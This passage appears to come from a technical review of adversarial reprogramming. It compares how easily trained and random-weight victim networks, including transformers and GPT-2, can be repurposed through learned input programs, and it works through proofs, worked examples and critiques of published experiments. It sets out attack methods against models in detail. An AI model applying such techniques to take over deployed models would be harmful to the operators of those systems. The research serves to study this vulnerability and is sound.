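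In an untrained transformer, the weights that determine attention are small and random, so all patches tend to receive about the same attention, and the result is close to a plain average of all the tokens. The later layers are random too, but the optimiser can adjust each word's square until those layers give the right answer.

Position is harder to recover. Attention by itself ignores the order of the patches, so the network adds a separate vector to each patch to mark its place. In an untrained network, these vectors usually contain small random numbers, which the patch contents can easily outweigh. Training produces position vectors the network can use and attention patterns that depend on them.

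This account is inferred from how transformers work, and Neekhara and colleagues did not test it, but it fits the DNA results. On Splice, the untrained transformer scored 54.13 per cent. In the University of Toronto's *Splice dataset*, 1,655 of the 3,190 sequences contain neither kind of boundary, so always answering "neither" would score about 52 per cent. With the program-only control as the floor, the share of the gain reached without training is (54.13 − 50.41) / (95.31 − 50.41), or 0.08. On H3 the share is 0.26, but most of the accuracy there comes from letter frequencies, which the program can handle alone.

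A researcher could easily check how much of the 41-point gap on Splice comes from position vectors by enlarging them in the untrained transformer, or by copying them from the trained one and leaving everything else random. If accuracy rose sharply, that would mean the untrained network had mainly lacked usable information about position.

### Why do the convolutional networks fail on easy tasks?

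ResNet-50 lost 66 points on DBPedia when its weights were random. A word counter gets 97 per cent on the same task, so this drop does not measure how much ResNet-50's training contributed. The drop occurred mostly because the random network interfered with a program that could have done the task without it.

Task difficulty doesn't explain where this happens. The untrained ResNet scored 68.50 per cent on Yelp and 81.08 on IMDB, although both have two classes and all the ordinary classifiers scored higher on Yelp. The number of classes may have mattered on DBPedia, where 30.12 per cent is about what a network would get by classifying four of the 14 classes correctly and missing the rest. A short attack could also have contributed, since 100,000 steps of four texts each cover at most 400,000 texts, less than one pass through the 560,000 in either DBPedia or Yelp.

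Faulty normalisation is another possible explanation. All three convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which depends on stored statistics. The transformer uses layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance from each input and so works in an untrained network. The difference between the transformer and the other three could therefore be partly due to the type of normalisation.

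The code for these experiments, *Multimodal adversarial rerprogramming* (paarthneekhara, 2020), has a single switch for choosing a trained or random victim. The instructions don't mention setting the statistics of a random one. The statistics may still have been right, because in PyTorch, the library used here, that also depends on whether the network is in training or evaluation mode. But Englert and Lazić got about 90 per cent on handwritten digits from random networks of the same three families after setting the statistics, so the failures here may well be fixable.

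Of the three untrained networks, EfficientNet seems the most likely to have produced outputs that didn't depend on its input. On five of the six tasks, it scored about as well as guessing would. On H3 it scored 51.17 per cent, and by the counts in *DNA Sequence Classification by CNN* (Nelson, 2020), 51.2 per cent of the sequences belong to the larger class. The outputs of the other two must have depended at least partly on the input, because ResNet reached 82.37 per cent on AG News and Inception did very well on Splice.

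A second peer reviewer asked whether random networks were competitive because of a "deep image prior", the idea that a convolutional network's layout suits images even before training. The results don't support this explanation, since the transformer, which has no convolutional layers beyond its first step, was the most competitive of the four networks.

As with the surname attack, a trained output layer would help show whether the random networks lost the information or the label map failed to extract it. Neekhara and colleagues built such a layer only to handle victim networks with fewer classes than the new task. Given only ten ImageNet probabilities, the layer brought the trained ResNet-50 to 96.84 per cent on DBPedia, slightly better than the fixed map. They did not try it on an untrained network.

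### The Inception result on Splice

Neekhara and colleagues explain the transformer results by distinguishing tasks that need only keywords from tasks that need sequence structure. Inception V3 does not fit this pattern. Its untrained version did badly on text, but got 447 of the 490 Splice sequences right (91 per cent), only 19 fewer than the trained version. The untrained version also scored higher than the convolutional network the researchers trained from scratch, which got 83.87 per cent.

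One reason may be that Splice requires less analysis than it appears to. The possible boundary is always in the middle of the 60 letters, so a classifier can learn what each letter indicates at each position. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)* (1991) lists results for a perceptron, an older method that adds up a weight for each letter at each position. It misclassified 3.99 per cent of the sequences with no boundary and 16.32 and 17.41 per cent of those with the two kinds of boundary. Weighted by class size, its accuracy was about 90 per cent, close to that of the untrained Inception.

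A random network might be able to imitate a perceptron. Suppose its response is roughly linear, so that

score for class c ≈ Σ_i v_(c,i) · s(t_i),

where s(t_i) is the square for the letter at position i and v_(c,i) describes how strongly the victim's score for class c responds to each pixel there. The v's are random and fixed. To match a perceptron, the program needs a square for each letter that produces the right contribution at all 60 positions. Only differences between the three classes' scores matter, so each letter has 2 × 60 = 120 requirements to meet, and its square has 6,912 adjustable numbers. If the victim responds differently enough at different positions, a suitable square exists.

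On H3 the same calculation gives 500 requirements and 768 numbers per letter, which leaves far less room. This might be why the untrained Inception scored 16 points lower than its trained version there. The argument covers only capacity and assumes a linear response, which a deep network may not have. It also doesn't explain why Inception succeeded on Splice when ResNet failed. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, so their sensitivity to absolute position comes largely from the edges of the image and from how the squares line up with the network's steps. This sensitivity could vary a lot between architectures, or between random initializations of the same one.

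A variation on the shuffled-digit test of Elsayed and colleagues could show whether Inception uses fixed positions. The researcher would shuffle the letters of every sequence in the same random way, then train a new program. Each position would remain as informative as before, but adjacent letters would no longer be neighbours in the original DNA. If the untrained network still scored about 90 per cent, it would have to be using positions. If it fell towards 50, the random filters must have been picking up local patterns. Those patterns would have to be longer than three letters or tied to a place in the sequence, because counts of short runs reach only 72 per cent.

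The trained victims' lead over ordinary classifiers on Splice also depends on comparing them with weak ones. Neekhara and colleagues note that the trained transformer, at 95.31 per cent, beat every classifier they trained from scratch. But Nelson reached 97.5 per cent with a network of two convolutional layers, after much tuning, and reports 96.18 per cent for the published network on which he modelled it. The transformer was far more useful for this task with weights trained on photographs than with random weights, but a small network trained on 2,871 DNA sequences did slightly better.

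## What can a random network be made to do in principle?

An attacker can reprogram a random two-layer network to do a simple two-class task with accuracy as close to 100 per cent as they like, if the network has enough inputs and no more hidden neurons than inputs. Englert and Lazić proved this by constructing a program that works, so their proof doesn't show whether training would find one.

### Why the network has to be nonlinear

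Elsayed and colleagues described a case in which reprogramming is impossible. Suppose the victim is linear and its input consists of the data x followed by the program θ. Its output is then

v_x · x + v_θ · θ,

where v_x and v_θ are the victim's fixed weights for the two parts. The second term is the same for every x. The program can raise or lower all the outputs together, but it can't change how the victim weighs the parts of x.

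For example, let v_x be (1, −1), and let the new task be to tell (1, 1) from (−1, −1). The first term is 0 for both, so they get the same output whatever the program is. More linear layers wouldn't help, because a stack of linear layers computes the same kind of function as one. With a single output and two classes, the program only chooses where to cut a fixed ranking of the inputs. It can divide 20 inputs in at most 21 of the about one million possible ways.

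This argument applies only to programs that the attacker adds to the data or places beside it. If the program instead multiplies the data by a learned matrix E, a linear victim with weights v computes v · (Ex) = (Eᵀv) · x. As long as v isn't zero, the attacker can choose E to produce any weights they like, but the learned classifier is then in the program rather than the victim. The lookup tables in the text attacks are closer to this stronger kind of program.

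### Helpful and unhelpful neurons

A program can do more to a nonlinear network because it can switch neurons off. Englert and Lazić studied a network with d inputs, k hidden neurons and one output:

N(x) = Σ a_j · max(0, w_j · x), summed over j = 1, …, k.

The entries of each w_j are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, and each a_j is +1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The predicted class, +1 or −1, is the sign of the output.

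In the new task, inputs of class +1 resemble a vector φ, whose entries are each +1/√d or −1/√d, and inputs of class −1 resemble −φ. Neuron j is active for φ and inactive for −φ if w_j · φ is positive, and the reverse if it is negative. The sign of a_j determines whether an active neuron raises or lowers the output.

A neuron is helpful if a_j (w_j · φ) is positive, because it then pushes the output in the right direction for the class that activates it. If the product is negative, the neuron is unhelpful. In a random network, each neuron is equally likely to be helpful or unhelpful, so their effects roughly cancel.

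Adding a program p to the input changes what neuron j receives from w_j · x to w_j · x + w_j · p. The extra term doesn't depend on x, so it acts as a bias. The attacker wants this bias to be 0 for helpful neurons and strongly negative for unhelpful ones. Englert and Lazić set the target values

p′_j = 0 if neuron j is helpful, and −√(d/u) if it is unhelpful,

where u is the number of unhelpful neurons. They then solve Wp = p′ for p, where W is the matrix whose rows are the w_j.

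### An example with four neurons

Let d = k = 4 and φ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. The weights are simple vectors instead of random ones to keep the arithmetic easy, where e₁ is (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on. The last two columns give each neuron's activation without and with the program.

| Neuron | w_j | a_j | a_j (w_j · φ) | Bias from p | Activation for φ | Activation for −φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e₁ | +½ | +¼, helpful | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
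| 2 | −e₂ | −½ | +¼, helpful | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | e₃ | −½ | −¼, unhelpful | −√2 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | −e₄ | +½ | −¼, unhelpful | −√2 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

Without a program, φ activates neurons 1 and 3, which contribute +0.25 and −0.25, so the output is 0. For −φ, neurons 2 and 4 cancel in the same way, so both classes produce the same output.

Two neurons are unhelpful, so each needs a bias of −√(4/2) = −√2. The equations Wp = p′ are

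p₁ = 0, −p₂ = 0, p₃ = −√2, −p₄ = −√2,

and the program is p = (0, 0, −√2, √2). Its length is 2, which is √d. With this program, neurons 3 and 4 stay off for both classes. The output is +0.25 for φ and −0.25 for −φ, so the network now classifies both correctly.

### Noisy inputs

The theorem also covers noisy versions of φ and −φ, drawn from what Englert and Lazić call a Bernoulli data model. Each example has a class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and starts as yρφ, where ρ sets the length of the input. Each coordinate then flips sign independently with probability ½ − τ, so at τ = 0.4 one coordinate in ten flips on average. As τ approaches 0, the flip probability approaches ½ and little information about the class remains. The model is loosely based on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white.

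The four-neuron network is only moderately robust to noise, because its two remaining neurons each depend on a single coordinate. At τ = 0.4 and ρ = 1, both coordinates are intact 81 per cent of the time, in which case the answer is right. If one has flipped, the output is 0, and if both have, the answer is wrong. With more neurons, the errors tend to average out.

Corollary 1 of the paper describes what happens as networks get larger. It assumes that

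k = Θ(d^η_k), ρ = O(d^η_ρ), 1/τ = O(d^η_τ) and 1/τ → ∞,

with exponents between 0 and 1 that satisfy

η_ρ < 1 − η_k/2 and η_τ < η_k/2.

If the width k grows like some power of the input dimension d, the inputs don't get too long, and the task gets harder but not too quickly, then the reprogrammed network's accuracy, averaged over random weights, approaches 100 per cent as d grows.

The limit on ρ keeps the unhelpful neurons off. Their bias is roughly −√(d/k), while the data typically contributes about ρ/√d to each neuron, so ρ has to be small compared with d/√k. The limit on τ keeps the helpful neurons' combined signal, which is proportional to τ, above the random variation, which is proportional to 1/√k. If k grows like √d, for example, ρ must grow more slowly than d^0.75 and 1/τ more slowly than d^0.25. If k grows in proportion to d, both limits are d^0.5. Widening the network therefore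 lets it handle noisier tasks but reduces the length of the inputs it can handle.

The limit on ρ fits Englert and Lazić's experiments, in which most networks did best when the digit was small or faint. But the theorem doesn't explain why very faint digits failed, because in the two-layer construction, shrinking the input shrinks the output in proportion and leaves its sign unchanged.

With one coordinate in ten flipped, the constants in the proof guarantee about 97 per cent accuracy only for networks with more than 25,000 hidden neurons. This number is probably far higher than necessary. A rough estimate from the average and spread of the helpful neurons' contributions suggests that a few dozen would be enough.

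### Why the width can't exceed the input dimension

The system Wp = p′ has one equation for each of the k neurons and one unknown for each of the d entries of the program. If k is at most d, the rows of a random W are linearly independent with probability 1, so a solution exists for any choice of biases. If k is larger than d, there are more equations than unknowns and usually no solution.

The problem appears when we add a fifth neuron to the example, with weights (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and a positive a_j, which makes it helpful. It should have a bias of 0, but the program already gives it −√2/√2 = −1. Its response to φ is only about 0.71, so the program switches it off along with the unhelpful neurons. An attacker might still find a compromise that works, but the proof no longer provides one.

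Even the first layer of a typical image network breaks this condition. ResNet-50 takes 150,528 numbers as input, and its first layer produces 802,816.

When k is much smaller than d, the program's length is close to √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. As k approaches d, the equations become nearly redundant and the program can be much longer.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers one hidden layer and two classes, and Englert and Lazić leave deeper networks to future work. More classes would make the construction harder, because each class has its own output with its own a_j. A neuron that helps one output may hurt another, and the program can only switch it off for both.

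The task is also easy, since the sign of φ · x gives the best possible answer. But the program is the same for every input, so the victim does all the classifying. The theorem is therefore better evidence about random networks than most of the text experiments, where the program could do much of the task.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the program. Englert and Lazić calculate p from the exact weights and from φ, whereas gradient descent has to reach it in small steps from a random start. If one of those steps switches off every neuron for every training example, the gradient is zero and the search stops.

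When there are few possible programs, researchers can avoid this problem by trying them all. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* reports such an experiment on two small networks trained to classify upright MNIST digits. The new task was to say whether a digit turned by 90 degrees was odd or even. The program could only rotate the image, in one of four ways, and the label map assigned each of the ten outputs to "odd" or "even", which gave 4,096 combinations. With the best combination, the trained networks reached 99.0 and 99.4 per cent accuracy on unseen digits. Random-weight versions reached 56.5 and 49.3 per cent, where guessing gets about 50. Because every combination was tried, the optimiser can't explain this failure. But the programs were extremely limited, and one of them turned the digit upright, which gave the trained networks the kind of image they had already learned to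 classify.

### Random weights with learned biases

A broader result holds if the attacker can set the hidden neurons' biases directly. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved that a wide enough network with one hidden layer and fixed random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. For any margin of error and any probability below 1, there is a width at which suitable biases exist with at least that probability.

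The proof also works by switching neurons off. It starts from a small trained network that approximates the desired function, then generates so many random neurons that some are almost identical to the trained ones. Very negative biases switch off all the rest.

This requires an absurdly large number of random neurons. With 784 pixels and ten outputs, each neuron has 794 weights. If each weight has to fall within a particular tenth of its range, the chance that a random neuron matches is 1 in 10⁷⁹⁴. Williams and colleagues say that the proof overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude, and their experiments support this. They used one random network with 32,000 hidden neurons for seven image tasks, including MNIST, and learned a separate set of biases for each. It did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks and was clearly worse only on Kuzushiji-MNIST.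 Each task required learning 32,000 biases, compared with about 25 million parameters for full training.

Williams and colleagues also trained networks only by keeping or removing neurons. On MNIST, this method reached 91.9 per cent accuracy and kept about 4,500 of 10,000 neurons. Learning biases did slightly better, at 93.4 per cent.

The scale of the random weights still matters when the width is fixed. In recurrent networks that had to generate an oscillating signal, learning the biases failed when the recurrent weights were slightly too small. At nine tenths of the required scale, the network produced the first peak and then went flat. Fully trained networks weren't sensitive to the starting scale.

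### An input program is weaker than free biases

With an added program, the attacker can produce any first-layer biases they want if the number of hidden neurons, k, is at most the number of inputs, d. In a wider layer, they can produce only a small subset of the possible biases. For example, with 784 inputs and 32,000 hidden neurons, a program has only 784 adjustable numbers to control 32,000 biases. The proof for learned biases needs a very wide layer like this, so it doesn't apply to reprogramming.

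The difference grows in deeper networks. A learned bias in the second layer adds the same amount for every input. The program reaches that layer only through the first, so its effect depends on which first-layer neurons the data has activated. An attacker therefore can't use the program to switch off a chosen second-layer neuron without affecting others.

### Deep random networks and stronger programs

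*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves a capacity result for programs that multiply a deep network's input. Among transformers that consist only of attention layers, a wide enough random one can, with probability 1, imitate any smaller one with the same number of layers and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer). The attacker only has to choose the right embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector.

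The proof requires long vectors, whose length grows roughly as the number of heads raised to the power of the number of layers. In one of the experiments, the transformers had two heads of size 30, four layers and a vocabulary of 30 tokens. For that size, the formula requires vectors of 2,280 numbers, compared with 60 in a standard design. The embedding matrix then has 68,400 entries, more than twice the 28,800 weights of the transformer being imitated. In effect, the program contains the imitated transformer's weights, and the random transformer carries out that transformer's calculations.

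Gradient descent often failed to find such a program. One task was to look up the character that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, then repeat the lookup twice more. A fully trained attention-only transformer got 99.5 per cent right, while random ones with trained input and output matrices averaged 32.6 per cent. Guessing would get 20 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation. Adding layer normalisation and shortcuts around the layers, which make training easier, raised the random transformers to 92.6 per cent. The proof doesn't cover layer normalisation, so it doesn't apply to these modified transformers.

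### The Gaussian-process argument

The Gaussian-process theory that Elsayed and colleagues cited comes from two papers on very wide random networks. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that the function a random network computes becomes more like a draw from a Gaussian process as its layers get wider. In a Gaussian process, the outputs for any finite set of inputs vary from draw to draw according to a joint bell curve. A function K(x, x′), called the kernel, describes how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together.

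Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, worked out how to compute the kernel layer by layer and used it to classify images. Their prediction for a new input x* is

K(x*, D) · [K(D, D) + σ²I]⁻¹ · t,

where D is the set of training inputs, t contains their labels, σ² is the assumed noise in the labels and I is the identity matrix. With 50,000 training digits this reached 98.8 per cent accuracy on MNIST, slightly more than the best trained network in the comparison. No middle layer had learned anything.

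However, this formula uses the training labels directly. It averages over all the random functions, giving more weight to those that fit the labels, which is equivalent to fitting a new output layer to infinitely many random features. A reprogrammer has only one random function and can't refit its output. They have to find a single p for which that function gives the right answer at x + p for nearly every x. Neither paper calculates how likely such a p is to exist.

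The two theories also apply to opposite kinds of network. The Gaussian process appears when the width goes to infinity with the input dimension fixed, whereas Englert and Lazić's construction requires a width no greater than the input dimension.

Even with the full Gaussian-process calculation, depth can destroy the information that distinguishes inputs. With ReLU neurons, the outputs for any two inputs eventually become perfectly correlated as layers are added. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell to chance once the remaining differences were too small for the computer's numerical precision.

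Elsayed and colleagues also cited a result that the number of output patterns a network can produce as its input moves along a path can grow exponentially with depth, but those patterns may not include the one the attacker needs. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* gives an upper limit on the number of ways an attacker can label a set of inputs by adding a program to them. For a two-class ReLU network with 784 hidden neurons and a program of 784 numbers, by the paper's formula, the attacker can produce at most about 2³⁴⁰⁰⁰ of the 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible ways to label 60,000 inputs. The limit is the same for trained and random weights, so it can't explain a difference in how well the two can be reprogrammed.

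*Model Reprogramming Demystified* (2025) uses a kernel analysis and finds that reprogramming with a fixed label map tends to work if the victim network does its original task well. But its formula for the victim includes that task's labels, so the analysis doesn't compare trained and untrained networks.

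## Can training make a network harder to reprogram?

In theory, training can make a network harder to reprogram. Englert and Lazić proved that if a two-layer network trains for long enough on a certain kind of data, no program can make it do some very simple tasks much better than guessing. An attacker can reprogram the same kind of network while its weights are still random. The experimental evidence is weaker. Training on unsuitable data has mostly just failed to make reprogramming easier, and the main claim that it makes reprogramming harder comes from an image-restoration study with several weaknesses.

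### A network that collapses onto two directions

The proof applies to training data with two classes that are orthogonally separable. This means that for any two examples x and x′,

x · x′ > 0 if they belong to the same class, and x · x′ ≤ 0 if they don't.

Each example then points within 90 degrees of every other example in its class and at least 90 degrees away from every example in the other class. This condition holds, for example, when one class contains the points (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the other contains (−2, −1) and (−1, −2).

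The network trains by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss can get closer and closer to zero but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing. Their relative sizes settle down, however, and Corollary 3 of the paper describes the result. Every hidden neuron either becomes negligible compared with the rest or points along one of two vectors. One of these, v₊, is the shortest vector with v · x ≥ 1 for all examples of class +1. The other, v₋, is the equivalent for class −1. For the four points above, they are (⅓, ⅓) and (−⅓, −⅓). Apart from its overall scale, the network now computes

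N(x) = max(0, v₊ · x) − max(0, v₋ · x).

The trained network behaves as if it had two hidden neurons, however many it started with. The attack on a random network worked by switching off the unhelpful neurons in a varied set, and training has removed that variety.

The theorem also sets two conditions on the starting weights. The norm of each neuron's incoming weight vector must equal the absolute value of its outgoing weight, and for each class, some neuron must already push at least one example in the right direction. The random networks in the previous section don't meet the first condition. But multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number doesn't change what the network computes, so these networks can be rescaled to meet it. The theorem can therefore apply to a network that an attacker could have reprogrammed before training.

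### Why no program can rescue it

The new task is the noisy one from the previous section. Examples of class +1 are noisy copies of a vector φ, examples of class −1 are noisy copies of −φ, and each coordinate flips sign with probability ½ − τ. If the angle between φ and u = v₊ − v₋ is more than 90 degrees, then u · x tends to be negative for examples x of class +1 and positive for those of class −1.

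With a program p, the network answers +1 only if v₊ · (x + p) is larger than v₋ · (x + p), which means that

u · x > −u · p.

If u · p is negative or zero, this requires u · x to be positive. That is rare in class +1, so the network gets most of that class wrong. If u · p is positive, it gets most of class −1 wrong for the same reason. The attacker can choose which class to sacrifice but can't save both. Proposition 4 turns this into a limit that holds for every program:

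accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · exp(−2dτ² cos² α),

where d is the number of inputs and α is the angle between u and φ.

For d = 784 (the number of pixels in an MNIST digit), τ = 0.1 and a cosine of −0.5, the exponent is −3.92 and the limit is about 0.51. The task itself is easy, because counting the pixels that match φ would classify almost every example correctly even though four in ten pixels flip. A random network with 784 hidden neurons would get about 99 per cent right, by the same kind of rough estimate as in the previous section.

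Half of all directions lie more than 90 degrees from u. Englert and Lazić point out that no label map chosen in advance avoids this problem, because each map works badly for half of the directions. But an attacker who knows the task can choose the map to suit it. In the example, they could swap the two labels and use a program that keeps both kinds of neuron active, so that the output is u · x. This would classify about 99.8 per cent of examples correctly.

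The formula is also uninformative for most directions. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to u, with a cosine typically about 0.04 in size, which makes the limit 99 per cent. But the formula is loose, and a bell-curve estimate gives a limit of about 71 per cent for such a direction, or 79 per cent with the labels swapped. So for most tasks of this kind, the fully trained network is probably much harder to reprogram than a random one, even with the better label map.

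These conditions are far from those of an ImageNet classifier. The network has two layers and two classes and trains forever. Ordinary images also aren't orthogonally separable. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, any two images that share a bright pixel have a positive dot product, so a 3 and an 8 that share one violate the condition. Corollary 3 gives no estimate of how long the collapse takes, and Englert and Lazić left it to future experiments to test whether long training can make reprogramming fail in practice.

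They describe longer training as a possible defence, but it might have a drawback. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) mentions their result alongside work by Frei and colleagues, who studied the same tendency of training on clustered data. In that setting, the tendency led to networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, even though robust networks that fit the data exist.

The kernel analysis in *Model Reprogramming Demystified* links success on the new task to success on the original one, which suggests that training makes a network easier to reprogram. The link depends on an assumption about the victim's features that the researchers say nobody can check in practice. In their experiments, deeper victims of two architectures had lower losses on both tasks, as predicted, but plain convolutional networks didn't. With a frame around CIFAR-10 photographs, the accuracy of these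 networks on the new task fell from 15.2 to 11.2 per cent as their accuracy on the original task rose from 62 to 73 per cent. Guessing would get 10 per cent, so this is weak evidence that better training made them harder to reprogram. The experiments included no untrained victims.

### When one program has to suit every image

The linear model of Zheng and colleagues, mentioned earlier, approximates the loss for a program δ as

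L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ · g.

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels in the frame, averaged over all the images. Each of these pixels can range from −1 to 1. The best program sets a pixel to −1 where g is positive and to 1 where g is negative, which lowers the loss by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of g's entries.

Suppose there are two images and two pixels, and the gradients are (0.3, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.4). A separate program for each image could lower its loss by 0.5. The average gradient is (0.2, 0.1), so a shared program lowers the average loss by only 0.3. The alignment measure r is the ratio of the two:

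r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖gᵢ‖₁) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

The measure r equals 1 only if no pixel has gradients of opposite sign for different images. Orthogonal gradients don't guarantee this, although Zheng and colleagues write that they do. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal but give r = 0.5. The measure also leaves out the overall size of the gradients, which matters in the model and may be very small in an untrained victim. Zheng and colleagues report r for each task but not ‖g‖₁.

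They tested the model on fourteen combinations of victim and task. Six used AlexNet and EfficientNet trained on ImageNet, with MNIST, handwritten Chinese digits and CIFAR-10 as new tasks. Four used AlexNet and CWNet, a small convolutional network, trained on one kind of digit and tested on classifying the other. The last four used the untrained networks described earlier. The table shows the results for AlexNet and CWNet, with r as a percentage.

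| Victim | Trained on | New task | Accuracy | r before attack | r after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | MNIST | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| AlexNet | Chinese digits | MNIST | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| AlexNet | Nothing | MNIST | 20.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| CWNet | Chinese digits | MNIST | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| AlexNet | MNIST | Chinese digits | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
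| AlexNet | Nothing | Chinese digits | 28.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| CWNet | MNIST | Chinese digits | 45.3 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |

Zheng and colleagues expected a network trained on Chinese digits to be easy to reprogram for MNIST, since both tasks involve handwritten digits, but the attack failed despite their efforts to tune it. For AlexNet on MNIST, training on ImageNet raised the attack's accuracy by about 70 points, while training on Chinese digits raised it by 1.3 points, or 13 of the 1,000 test images. The training gap therefore depends heavily on the training data, and a gap near zero may only mean that the data was unsuitable.

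Their explanation is that a large network trained on a small, simple dataset, here only 7,000 Chinese digits, still computes a simple function because many of its layers end up doing much the same thing. This would be a milder version of the collapse in Corollary 3, though they did not check the victims' layers.

The blank border may be a simpler explanation. Zheng and colleagues padded small images with zeros to fill the 224 by 224 pixel input, so the victims trained on digits had probably received only zeros around the edge, exactly where the program goes. ImageNet photographs fill the whole input, so victims trained on them had learned to handle patterns in that area. Training a victim on Chinese digits enlarged to full size would show whether the border or the simplicity of the data was the cause.

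### Does alignment predict success?

The two victims trained on Chinese digits had by far the highest alignment before the attack, above 92 per cent, but were among the worst to reprogram. Before the attack, victims tended to put nearly all the new images into one or a few classes. The gradients can then align in a direction that moves images out of those classes, while containing little information about how to tell the digits apart. These two cases are the main reason that the correlation before the attack, mentioned earlier, was not significant. After the attack, the correlation was 0.98.

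The correlation between success and alignment measured after the attack is little help in predicting success, as Englert and Lazić objected. It could also arise because success raises the alignment. Once a victim classifies an image correctly and confidently, that image's gradient is close to zero. If n images still have sizeable gradients with random signs, the alignment r is about 1/√n, which is 3.5 per cent for 800 images and 22 per cent for 20. The values measured after the attack were 3 to 6 per cent for the untrained victims and those trained on Chinese digits, and 19 to 21 per cent for the four victims that reached 90 per cent accuracy.

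The model is more accurate about frame size. It predicts that more pixels help, and for AlexNet trained on ImageNet, accuracy on MNIST rose from 76.5 to 84.6 to 90.1 per cent as the program's width grew from 64 to 128 to 224 pixels. Zheng and colleagues consider frame size a much smaller factor than alignment.

### Untrained networks that restore photographs

Jiang and Han (2024), in *Generalizing to Out-of-Sample Degradations via Model Reprogramming*, report that untrained victims worked better than trained ones. They wanted to restore photographs with kinds of damage absent from the training data. A learned input module turns each photograph into two three-channel images, which a frozen convolutional network called Res12 processes. A learned output module then combines the results with the original photograph. Jiang and Han trained both modules on hazy and low-resolution photographs, then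 tested the system on these and on photographs with rain, noise and blur. They measured performance by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where an increase of 3 decibels (dB) roughly halves the squared error.

The text states that reprogramming untrained models "yields superior performance" and refers to a chart, but it doesn't give the size of the difference. It gives scores for untrained victims under four standard schemes for drawing random weights: 17.33, 17.54, 18.70 and 20.84 dB. The highest score is identical to the main result for the reprogrammed Res12, so that result apparently came from an untrained network. A Res12 trained on the same two kinds of damage and used without reprogramming scored 19.16 dB, so only one of the four untrained victims beat it.

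The scores of 17.33 and 20.84 come from two versions of the same scheme, one drawing weights from a normal distribution and the other from a uniform distribution. In their standard form, both versions give the weights the same variance, so the 3.5 dB difference may be mostly chance. An advantage for untrained victims would have to be larger than that to be convincing. Each trained victim in the comparison had also learned to remove only one kind of damage.

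There is no program-only control. This matters because the output module receives the original photograph as well as the victim's output, so it could learn to do much of the restoration itself. Giving this module two processing blocks instead of one raised the score from 20.84 to 21.38 with the victim unchanged. On hazy photographs, the reprogrammed network scored 17.75, while the trained network alone scored 21.91. One might expect this result if the victim had never learned to remove haze.

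Jiang and Han suggest that untrained networks have "unorganized knowledge" that isn't specific to any task, which makes them less robust to adversarial noise and so easier to reprogram. They don't test this explanation, and it fits poorly with a result from Elsayed and colleagues, who found that an Inception V3 trained to resist such noise was about as easy to reprogram as the ordinary version. Jiang and Han also cite the cross-modal experiments of Neekhara and colleagues as a similar finding, but the untrained network did better in only one of those 24 comparisons.

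### What a negative training gap can mean

That one win was the untrained vision transformer's lead of 1.62 points on IMDB reviews, a task the program can do by itself. The learned modules in the restoration study may also be able to do their task by themselves. In such cases, the victim mainly has to pass the signal on without distorting it. A random network that roughly averages its input could do this better than a trained network that responds strongly to some patterns and ignores others. The negative gap then shows that the trained victim interfered, but not that its training was useless. On the Splice task, where the program needed help, the same trained transformer led the untrained one by 41 points.

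A negative gap can also come from the attack itself if researchers tune its settings only on the untrained network, or test a single random initialization that happens to be easy to reprogram.

Training could also make a victim network harder to reprogram by making it too specialised. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on images with meaningless labels and then on a different set of images. The first stage sped up the second in one setup but hurt it in another, which used a different scale of initial weights and a different number of classes. The researchers attribute the harm to specialisation in the later layers. Those layers could still adapt during the second stage, but in a reprogrammed victim they can't, so specialisation might do more damage. However, the later layers of ImageNet classifiers are presumably specialised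 too, and attackers reprogram those networks easily.

Researchers could look for this kind of harm by attacking copies of one victim saved at different points in its training. If accuracy on the new task rose at first and then fell, they could replace the weights in only the later layers of the final copy with suitably scaled random ones and attack it again. A recovery in accuracy would suggest that specialisation in those layers had caused the fall.

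## What does the control show for transformers and language models?

Frozen transformers usually do better with weights learned from text than with random weights, but the size of the difference depends on what else is trained. When Lu and colleagues trained only an input layer and an output layer around GPT-2, the pretrained model scored 57 points higher on MNIST digits than a randomly initialized one. When they also trained some small parts inside the network, the difference fell to 6 points. Most studies of frozen transformers train more than an adversarial program, so their results don't apply directly to attacks that change only the input.

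### A language model that classifies digits

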